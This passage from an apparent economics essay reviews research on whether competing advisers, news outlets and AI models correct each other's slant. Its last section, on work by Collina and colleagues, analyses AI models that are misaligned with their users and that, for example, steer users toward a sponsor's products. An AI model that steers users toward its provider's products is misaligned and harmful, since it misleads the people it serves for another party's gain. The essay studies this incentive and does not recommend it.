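With one seller, buyers corrected for most of the slant in the information they saw. With four, the slant was smaller, but buyers barely corrected for it and ended up hardly better off than with one.

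Zhang and Penczynski then tested possible reasons with 93 new buyers, who bid on products using the evidence that earlier sellers had chosen to show. Buyers might have been rewarding a generous seller, so in one version their bids had no effect on any seller's pay. They might have trusted a seller because they had picked him, so in another the experimenters picked the seller. In a third, all four sets of evidence came from sellers who had faced no competition. Buyers discounted their bids by almost nothing in all three versions.

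Penczynski and colleagues found in their 2025 paper that merely describing the situation as competitive makes buyers less sceptical. They compare this to the Peltzman effect, the tendency of people to take more risks when they feel protected. They also warn that firms could exploit it by making a market look more competitive than it is.

The difference between the two studies probably comes from what the advisers could show. In Sheth's experiment, the number on the screen was all there was to know about that adviser, so extra disclosure helped even a naive reader. In the Mannheim experiment, the buyer usually saw a flattering selection of information and had to correct for it herself. Real advice is usually more like the Mannheim experiment.

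Neither experiment tests the strongest argument for consulting rivals who have hard evidence, which is that one will prove what another hides. Each adviser knew only about their own numbers or products, so none could expose another.

### When two advisers contradict each other

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, tested the model in which the penalty for lying grows with the distance between the report and the truth. In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero. Two opposing advisers both knew the number, and the decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One adviser earned 800 points more if the decision-maker guessed positive, and the other earned 800 more if she guessed negative. An adviser lost about 8 points for every unit by which he misreported the number. The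 participants were 192 University of Trento students, who took part online.

The theory allows a wide range of outcomes. In the most informative equilibria, she is never wrong, whether she hears one adviser or two. In the less informative equilibria that resemble those in Vaccari's newspaper model, the payoffs imply these error rates:

| | One adviser | Two opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guesses in the less informative equilibrium | 47% | 38% |
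| Wrong guesses in the experiment | 27.8% | 26.0% |

Decision-makers did much better than in those equilibria, but adding a second adviser barely helped them. The advisers were worse off. Each lied by about as much on average as a lone adviser did, so together they spent roughly twice as much on lying. Each also changed the decision-maker's mind less often.

When both advisers reported the same sign, decision-makers followed them at least 98% of the time. When each adviser reported the sign that suited him, decision-makers guessed negative 51% of the time. Albertazzi and colleagues take this to mean that decision-makers ignored conflicting reports and were indifferent between the two guesses. That may be right, but the even split doesn't prove it. In Vaccari's model, the decision-maker should side with whoever reports the more extreme figure, which would also produce an even split because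 the two advisers are mirror images.

The balls give clearer evidence that contradictions mislead people. When the first adviser's slanted test reports red and the opponent's reports blue, the two results cancel exactly and the chance of red stays at 0.3. The chance is also 0.3 when neither adviser runs a test. Decision-makers guessed red 14% of the time when there were no tests, but 23% of the time after contradictory results (31% in the last ten rounds). They seem to have treated a disagreement as a sign that the odds were closer to even than they were.

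This should worry anyone who sets up a panel of rival advisers, because an adviser with a weak case doesn't have to win the argument if he can bring his chances closer to even just by contradicting his opponent.

### Exaggeration and jamming

When advisers can lie without penalty, the theory predicts the best results if each can be honest about a different part of the decision, as with contractors who report on each other's side of the river. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested the smallest version of Battaglini's idea, with two questions that each had two possible answers. Decision-makers could learn more from two advisers than from one. But in a 2014 version of the study, people followed the predicted strategies less closely when an adviser and the decision-maker no longer shared an interest in one of the questions.

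Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, found full revelation in particular settings, but decision-makers usually learned only part of the truth. An earlier version of their paper, *Communication With Multiple Senders and Multiple Dimensions*, traces the loss to the decision-makers, since the advisers' messages together nearly revealed the answer. Decision-makers used the messages well when the advisers' biases showed from the start which one to trust. When they had to use what an adviser said about one part of the decision to interpret the other part, they tended to treat the parts as separate questions. The flood-wall minister who offsets one bank's figure against the other's is therefore attempting something difficult.

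A second adviser has helped less when the answer is a single number. Albertazzi and colleagues cite two 2019 experiments in which an extra adviser left decision-makers no better informed. Advisers reported simultaneously in the experiment by Battaglini and colleagues, and in turn in the one by William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon. According to Wu and Ye, Battaglini's team thought the additional information had confused the decision-makers.

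In both experiments, a lone adviser had also revealed more than any equilibrium allows, which economists call *over-communication*. It turns up repeatedly in experiments with one adviser, and a common explanation is that many people dislike lying. A rival then has less to add than the theory suggests, because the lone adviser already reveals more than the theory assumes. The extra honesty may also disappear once there is a rival. Albertazzi and colleagues note that *Cheap talk games with two-senders and different modes of communication* (2021), by Bayindir and colleagues, found no statistically significant over-communication in an experiment with two advisers, whether the two spoke at the same time or in turn.

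Advisers can also obscure each other's reports. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two advisers reported on a number at the same time, and each adviser's bias was known only to himself. They exaggerated from the start. Over time they exaggerated more, and communication broke down.

Some exaggeration is harmless. If one adviser always adds 20 to the truth and the other always subtracts 20, the average of their reports is exactly right. But if both exaggerate more and more until one always says 100 and the other always says 0, the average is 50 whatever the truth is. Albertazzi and colleagues describe the overall result of this experiment as close to full revelation, so the exaggeration may have stayed mostly harmless, but it was increasing.

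Competition can also make listeners more trusting when advisers are free to lie. In *Trust me* (2022), by Agranov and colleagues, sellers sent messages about their goods, and the experimenters made lying psychologically uncomfortable. In the competitive version, a buyer heard from two sellers and picked one. Compared with the single-seller version, sellers lied more often, yet buyers believed them more readily, as in Mannheim, and both sides ended up worse off.

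### From students to real panels

The four experiments described in most detail here paid participants roughly €10 to $21 for a session of about an hour and kept changing who played with whom. This stopped advisers from building a reputation, which is useful for testing the models but isn't how most panels work. A minister who works with the same engineer for years can learn how often the engineer exaggerates, and the engineer has more to lose by exaggerating than the participants did.

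The decision-makers probably look more skilled than they are because the tasks were simple. They knew exactly what the advisers wanted and how likely each state was, and they only had to guess a colour or a number. They did worse when the inference was harder, as in the cheap-talk experiments with two questions.

In one variant of the Mannheim experiment, sellers could secretly buy five estimates on top of their original ten and choose which of the fifteen to show. They did so about a third of the time, and most often showed exactly ten, which hid the purchase. Buyers knew this was possible and became more suspicious. With one seller, their average bid was almost exactly right, but with four they still overbid by 19 points. A companion study, *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty* (Koch, Penczynski and Zhang, 2025), suggests that people may be less naive outside the laboratory when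 something prompts them to look harder.

Decision-makers may also do better after practising as advisers. The Mannheim students swapped roles halfway through each ten-round game. In games with four sellers, buyers overbid by 36 points in the first five rounds and by 15 in the last five, when every buyer had just played a seller. The improvement was only marginal in an analysis of all the games together, but letting a decision-maker spend an hour choosing what to hide from someone else would be easy to try.

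## Whether competing news outlets correct each other's slant

In most of the models so far, the decision-maker hears every adviser. The voter in Sanesi and Vaccari's model reads both newspapers. Real outlets need readers to make money, and most readers pick one or two outlets they like, much as people pick one AI model from several. A rival's correction may therefore never reach the people who were misled.

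Whether competition corrects slant depends on where the slant comes from. If a government or an owner is keeping a story out of one newspaper, a rival can profit by printing it, because readers would like to see it. But when readers like the slant, supplying more of it can also be profitable.

### What it costs to silence the press

In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, Besley and Prat (2006) model a politician who pays news outlets to suppress a scandal. All the outlets have proof of the scandal, and they can print only what they can prove. Readers go to whichever outlets carry the story, so those outlets share the extra revenue.

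Suppose staying in office is worth £11 million to a minister, and the story is worth £1 million to an outlet that has it alone. She pays in favours, such as a tax change that helps the owner's other businesses, and each £1 of benefit to the owner costs her £2.

If six outlets all publish the story, each earns only about £170,000 from it. But she can't buy their silence at that price, because if five agreed to keep quiet, the sixth could publish alone and earn the full £1 million. She therefore has to give every outlet £1 million, and each of these payments costs her £2 million. It is worth £10 million to her to silence five outlets, but not £12 million to silence six, so with six she doesn't try and the story comes out.

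As in Milgrom and Roberts's argument, one outlet with proof is enough to bring out a story the others leave unsaid. Each outlet wants the readers it would gain by breaking the story, so the outlets don't need opposing politics.

The outlets have to find the story first. In an extension of the model, they choose how much to spend on investigation, and the minister pays only those that have the proof. With these numbers, at least six outlets have to find the story before readers see it, so a hundred small newspapers without investigative reporters wouldn't help. The best-funded outlets are the ones she sometimes pays off, and the prospect of those payments is part of why their investigations are worth funding.

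Ownership affects how easily a government can influence a news outlet. Besley and Prat expect state-owned outlets to be the easiest to influence, unless something protects their independence, and private outlets with many shareholders to be the hardest. An owner with other businesses is easier to reward. Until 2003, for example, the group that owned the carmaker Fiat controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and it stood to gain from road building and limits on car imports.

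Peru under Alberto Fujimori offers unusually direct evidence of what it costs a government to buy the media's silence. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept records of his bribes, and Besley and Prat report that he paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians.

They also compare 88 countries. Corruption is on a scale from 0 to 6, where 6 is the worst:

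| | Average years the leader has been in office | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| State owns little of the newspaper market | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| State owns more than 30% of it | 12.4 | 3.7 |
| Newspaper ownership is less concentrated | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Five largest newspapers have over 75% of the market | 10.8 | 3.5 |

These differences fit the model, but they don't show that ownership causes corruption. A leader who has been in office for twelve years has had more time to take over newspapers. Besley and Prat call the evidence crude and warn against reading it as causal.

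### When readers want the slant

Economists have tried to measure how much slant comes from readers. Marginal Revolution's *Is “media bias” just good business?* (2006) describes a study in which Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro counted politically loaded phrases in US newspapers, such as "personal accounts" for privatized social security. They compared each newspaper's vocabulary with that of each party's politicians, and then with political donations in the zip codes it served. Newspapers seemed to match their slant to their customers. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reported that readers' preferences mattered more than owners' politics.

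Owners can still shift an outlet's slant when it has competitors. In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain studied US television stations that Sinclair, a conservative broadcaster, bought in 2017. Compared with other stations in the same markets, these moved to the right and covered more national politics. They lost few viewers, even though viewers could have switched to a rival station.

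Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, ask how competition affects newspapers when readers like to see their beliefs confirmed. In their model, newspapers slant the news by choosing which facts to include. For instance, if unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, two newspapers can slant the story in opposite directions without printing anything false. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and leaves out the earlier figure, while the other runs "Turnaround in Sight" and reports only the small increase.

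Readers in this model dislike both news that contradicts them and heavy slanting. If they mind both equally, each reader's ideal newspaper gives an impression halfway between the facts and what that reader already believes. Suppose consultants find that a flood wall would bring a town a net benefit of £2 million, but everyone in town already believes the figure is £10 million. A lone newspaper will leave its readers believing the benefit is £6 million. A second newspaper will do the same, so competition lowers the price without reducing the slant.

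Now suppose the town is divided, with beliefs spread evenly from a loss of £10 million to a gain of £10 million. A lone newspaper that wants to sell to everyone slants towards the middle and gives the impression of a £1 million gain. With two newspapers, one slants towards a gain of £15 million and the other towards a loss of £15 million, leaving their readers with the impression of an £8.5 million gain and a £6.5 million loss respectively.

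Each newspaper aims at a position more extreme than any reader's in order to avoid a price war. The closer their positions are, the more readers each could win by cutting its price, so both gain by moving apart. Mullainathan and Shleifer point out that a single company owning both newspapers wouldn't go beyond the most extreme readers, because it would have no price war to avoid.

In the same model, if readers wanted only the facts, neither a single newspaper nor two competing ones would slant the news. So this argument against relying on competition depends on what readers want.

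### Reading one newspaper or two

Mullainathan and Shleifer also consider a "conscientious reader" who reads everything. Suppose the consultants' report contains 20 facts of equal weight, 12 in favour of the wall and 8 against. Each newspaper prints all the facts that help its side and drops some of the others:

| | Facts for the wall | Facts against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants' report | 12 | 8 | 60% |
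| Newspaper that favours the wall | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| Newspaper that opposes it | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Someone who combines both | 12 | 8 | 60% |

Each newspaper prints what the other leaves out, so someone who reads both gets the whole report, even though each is more slanted than a newspaper without a competitor would be.

She has to combine the facts, because averaging the two overall impressions would give her 50%. Some people in the laboratory made a similar mistake when two slanted tests contradicted each other.

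Two newspapers on the same side help much less. Suppose the second also favours the wall but prints four of the facts against it, including the three in the first newspaper. A reader of both sees 12 facts for and 4 against, or 75% in favour, the same as from the second newspaper alone. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does, because newspapers take opposite sides only when their readers do. They expect someone who reads every newspaper to get a fuller account of domestic politics than of foreign countries about which most readers agree.

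The full recovery in the table also depends on every fact suiting one side or the other. If a fact embarrasses both groups of readers, neither newspaper has a reason to print it.

### Slanting to look accurate

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) showed that readers who want only the truth can still end up with slanted news if they can't tell which outlets are good. When a report contradicts what readers firmly believe, they reasonably suspect that the outlet got it wrong, so an outlet that cares about its reputation is tempted to tell them what they expect.

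For example, suppose readers think there is an 80% chance that a dam is sound. Half of outlets always find out the truth and print it. The other half get evidence that is right 90% of the time, and readers can't tell the two kinds apart. One of the weaker outlets finds evidence of a crack. If readers expect honest reporting, they will think there is a 43% chance that the outlet is one of the better ones if it reports the crack, and a 52% chance if it reports that the dam is sound. The outlet thinks the dam is probably cracked (a 69% chance), but it reports that the dam is sound to protect its reputation.

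If readers later learn that an outlet was wrong, they know it isn't one of the good ones, so its reputation falls to zero. With these numbers, a 30% chance that the truth comes out is enough to make the weaker outlet report the crack.

A rival outlet can check this kind of slant, and Gentzkow and Shapiro found that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce it. But the rival must have information that the first outlet's readers will hear and believe. Slant should also be weaker on subjects where events soon show who was right, such as the weather, than on subjects where readers may never find out.

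### Honest outlets that cover different things

More outlets can also cause trouble even when none of them slants the news. In Perego and Yuksel (2021), *Media Competition and Social Disagreement*, each outlet divides limited resources between aspects of a policy that everyone judges the same way, such as its quality, and aspects on which people differ. As the number of outlets grows, they give less attention to the first and more to the second.

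Suppose, for example, that a town votes on a flood wall, and the chance that it is built equals the share of voters who approve. The wall's engineering is either good or bad, which raises or lowers its value to every voter by 1. The wall will also either improve or spoil the northern riverbank, which raises or lowers its value to northern voters by 1.2. Independently, it will improve or spoil the southern riverbank, with the same effect for southern voters. All outcomes are equally likely, and each news outlet can investigate only one of these three questions.

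A lone outlet covers the engineering, because everyone cares about it. All voters approve the wall if the engineering is good and reject it if the engineering is bad, and each gains 0.5 on average. If there are two outlets, one can cover the northern bank and the other the southern bank. Each voter then reads about the question that matters most to him. This news would be worth 0.6 to him if he could decide on the wall by himself, compared with 0.5 for news about the engineering. But the other half of the town also votes, and it now relies on news that has no bearing on whether the wall is good for him, so his average gain falls to 0.3. The two halves of the town, which used to agree every time, now disagree half the time.

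Perego and Yuksel prove that in large enough societies, competition makes everyone worse off in this way, even after allowing for the lower prices it brings. They contrast this with models of partisan outlets that try to persuade the public, in which competition generally helps. An earlier draft (Perego and Yuksel 2018) extended the results to readers who follow several outlets, so reading more than one isn't a complete remedy.

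Some of the evidence fits. Perego and Yuksel cite a survey by Charles Angelucci and Andrea Prat in which supporters of different parties knew different political facts, and an experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues in which using social media increased political disagreement. Neither study tested the effect of adding more outlets.

### What happened when newspapers opened

Julia Cagé studied the effects of increased media competition using 287 local daily newspapers in France between 1944 and 2014. In *Lessons from new evidence on the consequences of increased media competition* (2017), she compares counties where a newspaper opened with similar counties where none did in the same years. Newspapers don't open at random, but in *Media competition, information provision and political participation* (2019), she reports that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

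When a newspaper opened, the existing ones lost nearly 20% of their circulation and about 40% of their revenue. They cut their number of journalists by 19% to 35%. The total number of journalists in the county didn't rise, and some journalists moved to the new newspaper. Cagé argues that the same journalists were now covering the same events twice.

She also examined what the newspapers printed from 2005 to 2012. An additional newspaper reduced the amount of hard news (news about public affairs) in each newspaper by 25% to 32%. Turnout in mayoral elections fell by about 0.3 percentage points.

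The inventors in Kartik and colleagues' model also searched less when a rival joined them, though the French newspapers cut back because they had less money to pay reporters. The effect on readers can be similar. A second newspaper might expose what the first leaves out, but not if neither can afford to cover council meetings.

Other countries had different results:

| | Period | Change in turnout from one more newspaper | Which newspapers mattered |
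|---|---|---|---|
| France, mayoral elections | 1944–2014 | −0.3 points | Those joining existing newspapers |
| United States, national elections | 1869–2004 | +0.3 points | Mainly the first in a market |
| Italy, municipal elections | 1993–2010 | +0.45 points | Later ones as well as the first |

The American figures come from *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson, who found that a second or third newspaper had a significantly smaller effect than the first. The Italian figures come from *Meet the Press*, by Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio (2014), who also found that local governments became more efficient and mayors more likely to be re-elected. The rise in re-election is compatible with Besley and Prat's theory. A more active press catches more bad politicians, but it also gives politicians a reason to behave better, so fewer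 may lose their jobs.

Differences among readers may explain some of the contrast. In France, Cagé found the most harm in counties where people had similar backgrounds, and little effect where backgrounds were more varied. A new newspaper can find new readers in a varied county, but where people are alike it mostly takes readers from the existing paper. In an early draft, Cagé (2014) suggests that Italian readers may have been varied enough for a new newspaper to expand the market. That would fit Mullainathan and Shleifer's view that variety among readers matters more than the number of newspapers, though they were writing about beliefs and Cagé measured differences in social background.

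None of these studies shows directly whether newspapers corrected each other. Turnout may rise because people know more or because a partisan newspaper has made them angry. Losing the only local newspaper is also different from losing one of several. Research summarized in the Benton Institute's *Why Losing Our Newspapers Is Breaking Our Politics* found that when US local newspapers closed, people relied more on national sources, which emphasize conflict between the parties.

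### Getting people to hear the other side

If opposing outlets report what a reader's usual source leaves out, she should learn something by switching. Researchers have tested this by paying people to switch.

In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2025) recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative US channel. They paid a randomly chosen group $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of its rival CNN during September 2020. These viewers learned facts, many about Covid, that CNN was covering heavily and Fox was not, and some of their political attitudes changed. They also became more likely to think that Fox would keep quiet if Donald Trump did something bad. Decision-makers in the disclosure experiments mostly lacked this kind of suspicion about silence. The effects on the Fox viewers largely faded after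 the payments stopped.

People may also not read a rival outlet even when it is available. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to get around internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. Access alone didn't lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news. When the researchers rewarded some of them for answering quizzes about stories in foreign outlets, those students began reading this news and kept doing so after the rewards ended. Their knowledge and political attitudes changed substantially, and the changes lasted.

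The difference in how long the effects lasted may come from what each group had been missing. The Chinese government had cut the students off from a category of news, and once they found it they wanted more, whereas the Fox viewers had always been able to watch CNN and had chosen not to.

Weaker encouragement to follow news from the other side has had smaller effects. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Ro'ee Levy offered more than 37,000 American Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative outlets. People offered outlets from the other side became less hostile to the opposing party, but their political opinions didn't measurably change. Facebook's algorithm also showed them fewer posts from these outlets than from outlets they agreed with.

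Exposure to the other side can even backfire. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to follow an automated account that passed on messages from the other side for a month. Republicans became more conservative, and Democrats did not change significantly. The messages came from politicians and campaigners as well as news outlets, so a lot of what participants saw may have been argument rather than facts their usual sources had left out.

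Correction worked best when the other outlet had facts that people's usual source had left out, and when somebody gave people a reason to spend hours with that outlet. Competition can help bring out the missing facts if outlets have separate owners, enough money for their own reporters, and readers who disagree with each other. It does little to get people to spend time with a rival outlet, because an outlet earns nothing by sending its readers there. But someone who sets up a panel of advisers can make sure the decision-maker hears both sides and sees the evidence each relies on.

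## When several misaligned AI models can serve a user as well as an aligned one

AI users can usually choose among several models, made by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each company has its own interests and might, for example, want its model to recommend a sponsor's products. Most research on *alignment*, which means giving a model the aims its user would want it to have, tries to align one model at a time. Collina, Goel and colleagues (*Emergent Alignment via Competition*, 2026) instead asked when a user could do as well with several misaligned models as with one aligned model. Here the advisers are the companies providing the models, and the decision-maker is the user.

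### What a single misaligned model gives away

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) work out how much a user can gain from one misaligned model. The user answers a list of yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each correct answer. The model has all the answers, but it aims to make her say yes as often as possible. It commits to how it will report before anyone knows the answers, as the prosecutor did with his investigation.

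The reporting plan that is best for the model closes at most half the gap between the user's own score and a perfect one. If she would get 6 out of 10 right on her own, the model's advice can raise her average score to 8 at most. She gains nothing if the answers are independent, but she can gain something if they are correlated. Yachbes and Tardos found a case with six questions in which her score rises by 26%.

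The proof uses a plan the model can always follow. The model makes up a second set of answers, drawn with the same odds as the real ones, and shows the user both sets without saying which is real. She then has no reason not to say yes wherever either set contains a yes. The model's best plan must produce at least as many yeses as this one, and she loses points for false yeses.

### When the providers' biases cancel

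Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults several medical models, each favouring one drug company's products. Suppose there are two drugs, each equally likely to be right for a patient. Prescribing the right one is worth 0.4 to the doctor and to both companies, and each company gains another 0.6 when she prescribes its own drug:

| Prescription | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Average of A and B |
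|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, correctly | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Drug A, wrongly | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Drug B, correctly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Drug B, wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each company wants its own drug prescribed to everyone. But the average of their payoffs is always the doctor's payoff plus 0.3, because every prescription gives the extra 0.6 to exactly one of them.

*Market alignment* generalizes this. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from action *a* in state *y*, and let *U*₁ to *U*ₖ be the payoffs of *k* providers, all between 0 and 1. The market is aligned with error *ε* if there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and state

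| *w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) | ≤ *ε*

Nobody has to know the weights, as long as they exist. In the example, both weights are ½, *c* is −0.3, and *ε* is 0.

Now suppose the right treatment is sometimes bed rest, which neither company sells. The average of their payoffs then favours either drug over rest by 0.3, and the best choice of *c* leaves an error of 0.15.

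Directly opposed advisers can fail the market alignment test completely. Suppose a prosecutor always wants a conviction and a defence lawyer always wants an acquittal, regardless of guilt. If a judge gains 1 from a correct verdict and nothing from a wrong one, no weighted combination of the lawyers' aims matches the judge's with an error below 0.5. Yet Gentzkow and Kamenica showed that these two lawyers reveal everything, so market alignment isn't necessary for a good outcome.

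The doctor's companies pass because they care somewhat about patients. Collina and colleagues allow weights that add up to more than 1, so even a little concern for patients is enough if the other interests cancel exactly. But if the companies cared a tenth as much about patients, the weights would have to be ten times as large, and the error from bed rest would also be ten times as large.

### Why the user loses at most 2*ε*

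Each provider first fixes how its model will reply at every point in any conversation, as a company does when it trains and releases a model. The user knows how every model behaves. She talks to each privately, combines what she learns with what she already knows, and takes the action that is best for her.

Let *V* be the user's average payoff in some equilibrium among the providers, and let *V*\* be what she would get from one perfectly aligned model. Suppose an aligned model could always lead her to the best action possible given her information and the models' information.

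1. Any provider could replace its model with the aligned one. The user could ignore all the others, so she would get at least *V*\*.
2. She would take the same best action whichever provider had switched, so every such switch has the same outcome.
3. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so none does better under that outcome than it does now.
4. The same is therefore true of any weighted average of their payoffs, including the one that is close to the user's.
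5. With *c* added, that average is at least *V*\* − *ε* after the switch and at most *V* + *ε* now.

So *V*\* − *ε* ≤ *V* + *ε*, which means that *V* ≥ *V*\* − 2*ε*.

In the example with two drugs, *ε* is 0, so the doctor always prescribes the right one. If she were right only three times in four, her average payoff would be 0.3 and the companies' would be 0.6. An aligned model would raise the companies' average to 0.7, so at least one of them would gain by releasing it. With bed rest as a third option, the theorem guarantees her only 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is less than the 0.13 she could expect from guessing if all three treatments were equally likely to be right.

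Milgrom and Roberts made a similar argument for hard evidence, assuming that for any wrong decision, some adviser would prefer the right one. Here the advisers' aims need to balance only on average, and the models can hold long conversations with a user who has information of her own.

Step 2 is why the theorem needs an aligned model that could lead her to the best action. If it could tell her only part of what she needed, she would combine that with what the other models said. The result might then depend on which provider had switched, and step 4 would average over different outcomes.

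The providers also have to take their rivals into account. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who initially believes there is a ⅔ chance that the defendant is guilty. She gains 2 from a correct verdict and 1 from a wrong one. The prosecutor gets the same payoff as she does when she convicts and nothing when she acquits, and the defence lawyer gets the reverse, so their payoffs add up to hers.

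Suppose 60 of 90 defendants are guilty, and each lawyer plans as though he were the only one. The prosecutor orders no tests, because the judge would convict everybody anyway. The defence lawyer orders a test that proves 30 people guilty and leaves the other 30 guilty people mixed with the 30 innocent, so the judge acquits those 60. Her average payoff is 5/3, the same as if she had convicted everyone without a test, whereas knowing who was guilty would give her 2. A prosecutor who expected this test would clear one of the innocent people, and the judge would then convict the other 59 in that group.

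### Testing the models and choosing one

In another version, the user tries out all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best on average. She again loses at most 2*ε*, and the aligned model no longer has to be able to lead her to the best action. If she is getting less than *V*\*, she will choose any provider that releases the aligned model. Since she uses only that model, the outcome is the same whichever provider releases it.

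In this model, providers care only about what the user does, whether or not she picks their AI. Subscription income would strengthen the argument, because a provider that switched would also win a customer. But the argument requires her to pick the AI that leads to the best decisions, and many news readers instead pick the outlet they find most agreeable.

In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) had already found, for a different reason, that a policymaker can learn everything by picking one adviser. In their example, a policy is equally likely to be good or bad. Each of two experts has a small chance, say 1%, of wanting whatever is best for the policymaker, and otherwise wants the policy adopted whether it is good or bad. Each commits to a way of reporting before he learns which kind of expert he is.

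| Whom she hears | How often she decides correctly |
|---|---|
| One expert, who has no rival | 50.5% |
| Whichever of two experts offers the more useful reports | 100% |
| Both experts | as little as 51% |

Suppose the user can consult only one of two experts. If one expert's reports would leave her in any doubt, the other can offer the same reports but reveal a little more of the truth, only in cases where he turns out to share her aims. She would choose him, and on average he would gain too. This continues until neither expert is hiding anything. If she hears both, they don't have to compete, and in one equilibrium a biased expert always recommends the policy.

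If there is no chance that either expert shares her aims, both can recommend the policy every time, and she is right only half the time. Collina and colleagues' theorem doesn't help here either, because both experts are biased in the same direction. The theorem does cover markets where every provider's aims are known and none match the user's, provided the providers' biases cancel out.

### A user who reasons imperfectly

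Collina and colleagues also consider a user who doesn't always choose the best action. At each turn she honestly tells the models how good each action looks to her. She then chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(*λ* × its estimated value), so she usually picks a good one. With 10 actions, she loses at most ln(10)/*λ* by choosing this way, or about 0.1 if *λ* is 23. She might also commit to behaving this way to get the guarantee that comes with it, much as Teja and colleagues' buyer commits to a purchasing rule.

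An aligned model then only has to teach the user roughly what each action is worth. Collina and colleagues show that a long enough conversation is enough to do this if her information and the model's are substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other, as with two noisy readings of the same gauge.

With 10 actions and 95% reliability, the paper's formula requires about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to bring the user's estimates within 0.1 of the truth. Real conversations may settle much faster, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

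### How many models it takes

Market alignment could also come about by accident. Suppose every company tries to build an aligned model and misses, and the errors are independent and average out to zero. The average of many such models will then be close to the user's aims. To get an error of at most *ε* with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, it is enough for the number of models *k* to satisfy

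*k* > ln(2 × actions × states / *δ*) / (2*ε*²)

With 10 actions, 10 states and 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is ln(4000), or about 8.29:

| Error *ε* | Largest loss, 2*ε* | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 104 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 415 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 41,471 |

Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so a loss of 0.2 is large. And 415 is far more than the number of companies that train leading models. Harder problems increase the number of models needed by less than one might expect. With 1,000 actions and 1,000 states, an error of 0.1 requires 876 models.

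The formula gives every model the same weight, and better weights might require far fewer models. But if all the models share a bias, averaging won't remove it, no matter how many there are.

The proof requires someone who has the misaligned aims and can change how the model behaves in response to rivals. A drug company can do that. If the aims are an accident of training, the model itself would have to adapt to its rivals. If it doesn't, it might be no more useful than the lawyers who ignored each other.

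### Tests with prompts and polls

To find out whether good weights exist in practice, Collina and colleagues wrote 100 versions of a prompt and treated a language model's answers to each version as one provider's aims. In the first test, the model scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an ordinary person might, and its answers to the original prompt represented the user. In the second, it rated films as an average viewer, and real people's average ratings from MovieLens represented the user.

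They fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the squared error on the rest. On ETHICS, the best weighting had about 52% less error than the best single version. On MovieLens, it had 71% less if the weights had to add up to 1, and 75% less if they didn't. When the weights didn't have to add up to 1, only about 18 of the 100 versions received any weight on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens.

A simple average of all 100 versions did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single version. This is evidence against the errors being independent, because independent errors that averaged out to zero would have left the simple average very close to the user's view.

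These tests don't show that a market of separately trained models is aligned. One model, GPT-4.1 mini, produced all the ETHICS answers, including those that stood in for the user, and this probably made a good match easier to find. Collina and colleagues got similar results with prompts based on six quite different characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, but changing the prompt doesn't change how a model was trained.

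A third test did use separate models. It drew on OpinionQA, a dataset of US opinion surveys with answers from individual people and nine language models. The best weighted combination of the models matched a person's answers better than any single model did, and the match generally improved with more models. But a model's survey answers may differ from what its provider wants users to do.

All three tests also measure average error, while the theorem's *ε* is the largest error for any action in any state. A weighting that is accurate on most questions could still be badly wrong on the one that matters to a particular user.

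### Computed markets

Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small markets in which the user picks one model. They used three payoff tables, each with five or six providers. Two were invented, and the third came from the ratings that fans of six genres gave to popular films.

In one set of calculations, each provider starts with the model it would release if it had no rivals, and the user picks the one that is best for her. The other providers then look for improvements. Each can gain only by offering a model that is better for both itself and her, since otherwise she won't switch. Her payoff therefore rises with every change until no provider can gain.

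Even in the worst equilibrium, the user's payoff was never below *V*\* − 2*ε*, as the theorem requires. It was usually higher, but it sometimes equalled that limit, so no better general guarantee is possible. Adding a second provider raised her payoff significantly in most cases. This may be partly because a provider that wants to be chosen has to be more useful than its rival, even when the market is some way from aligned.

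### Finding an equilibrium

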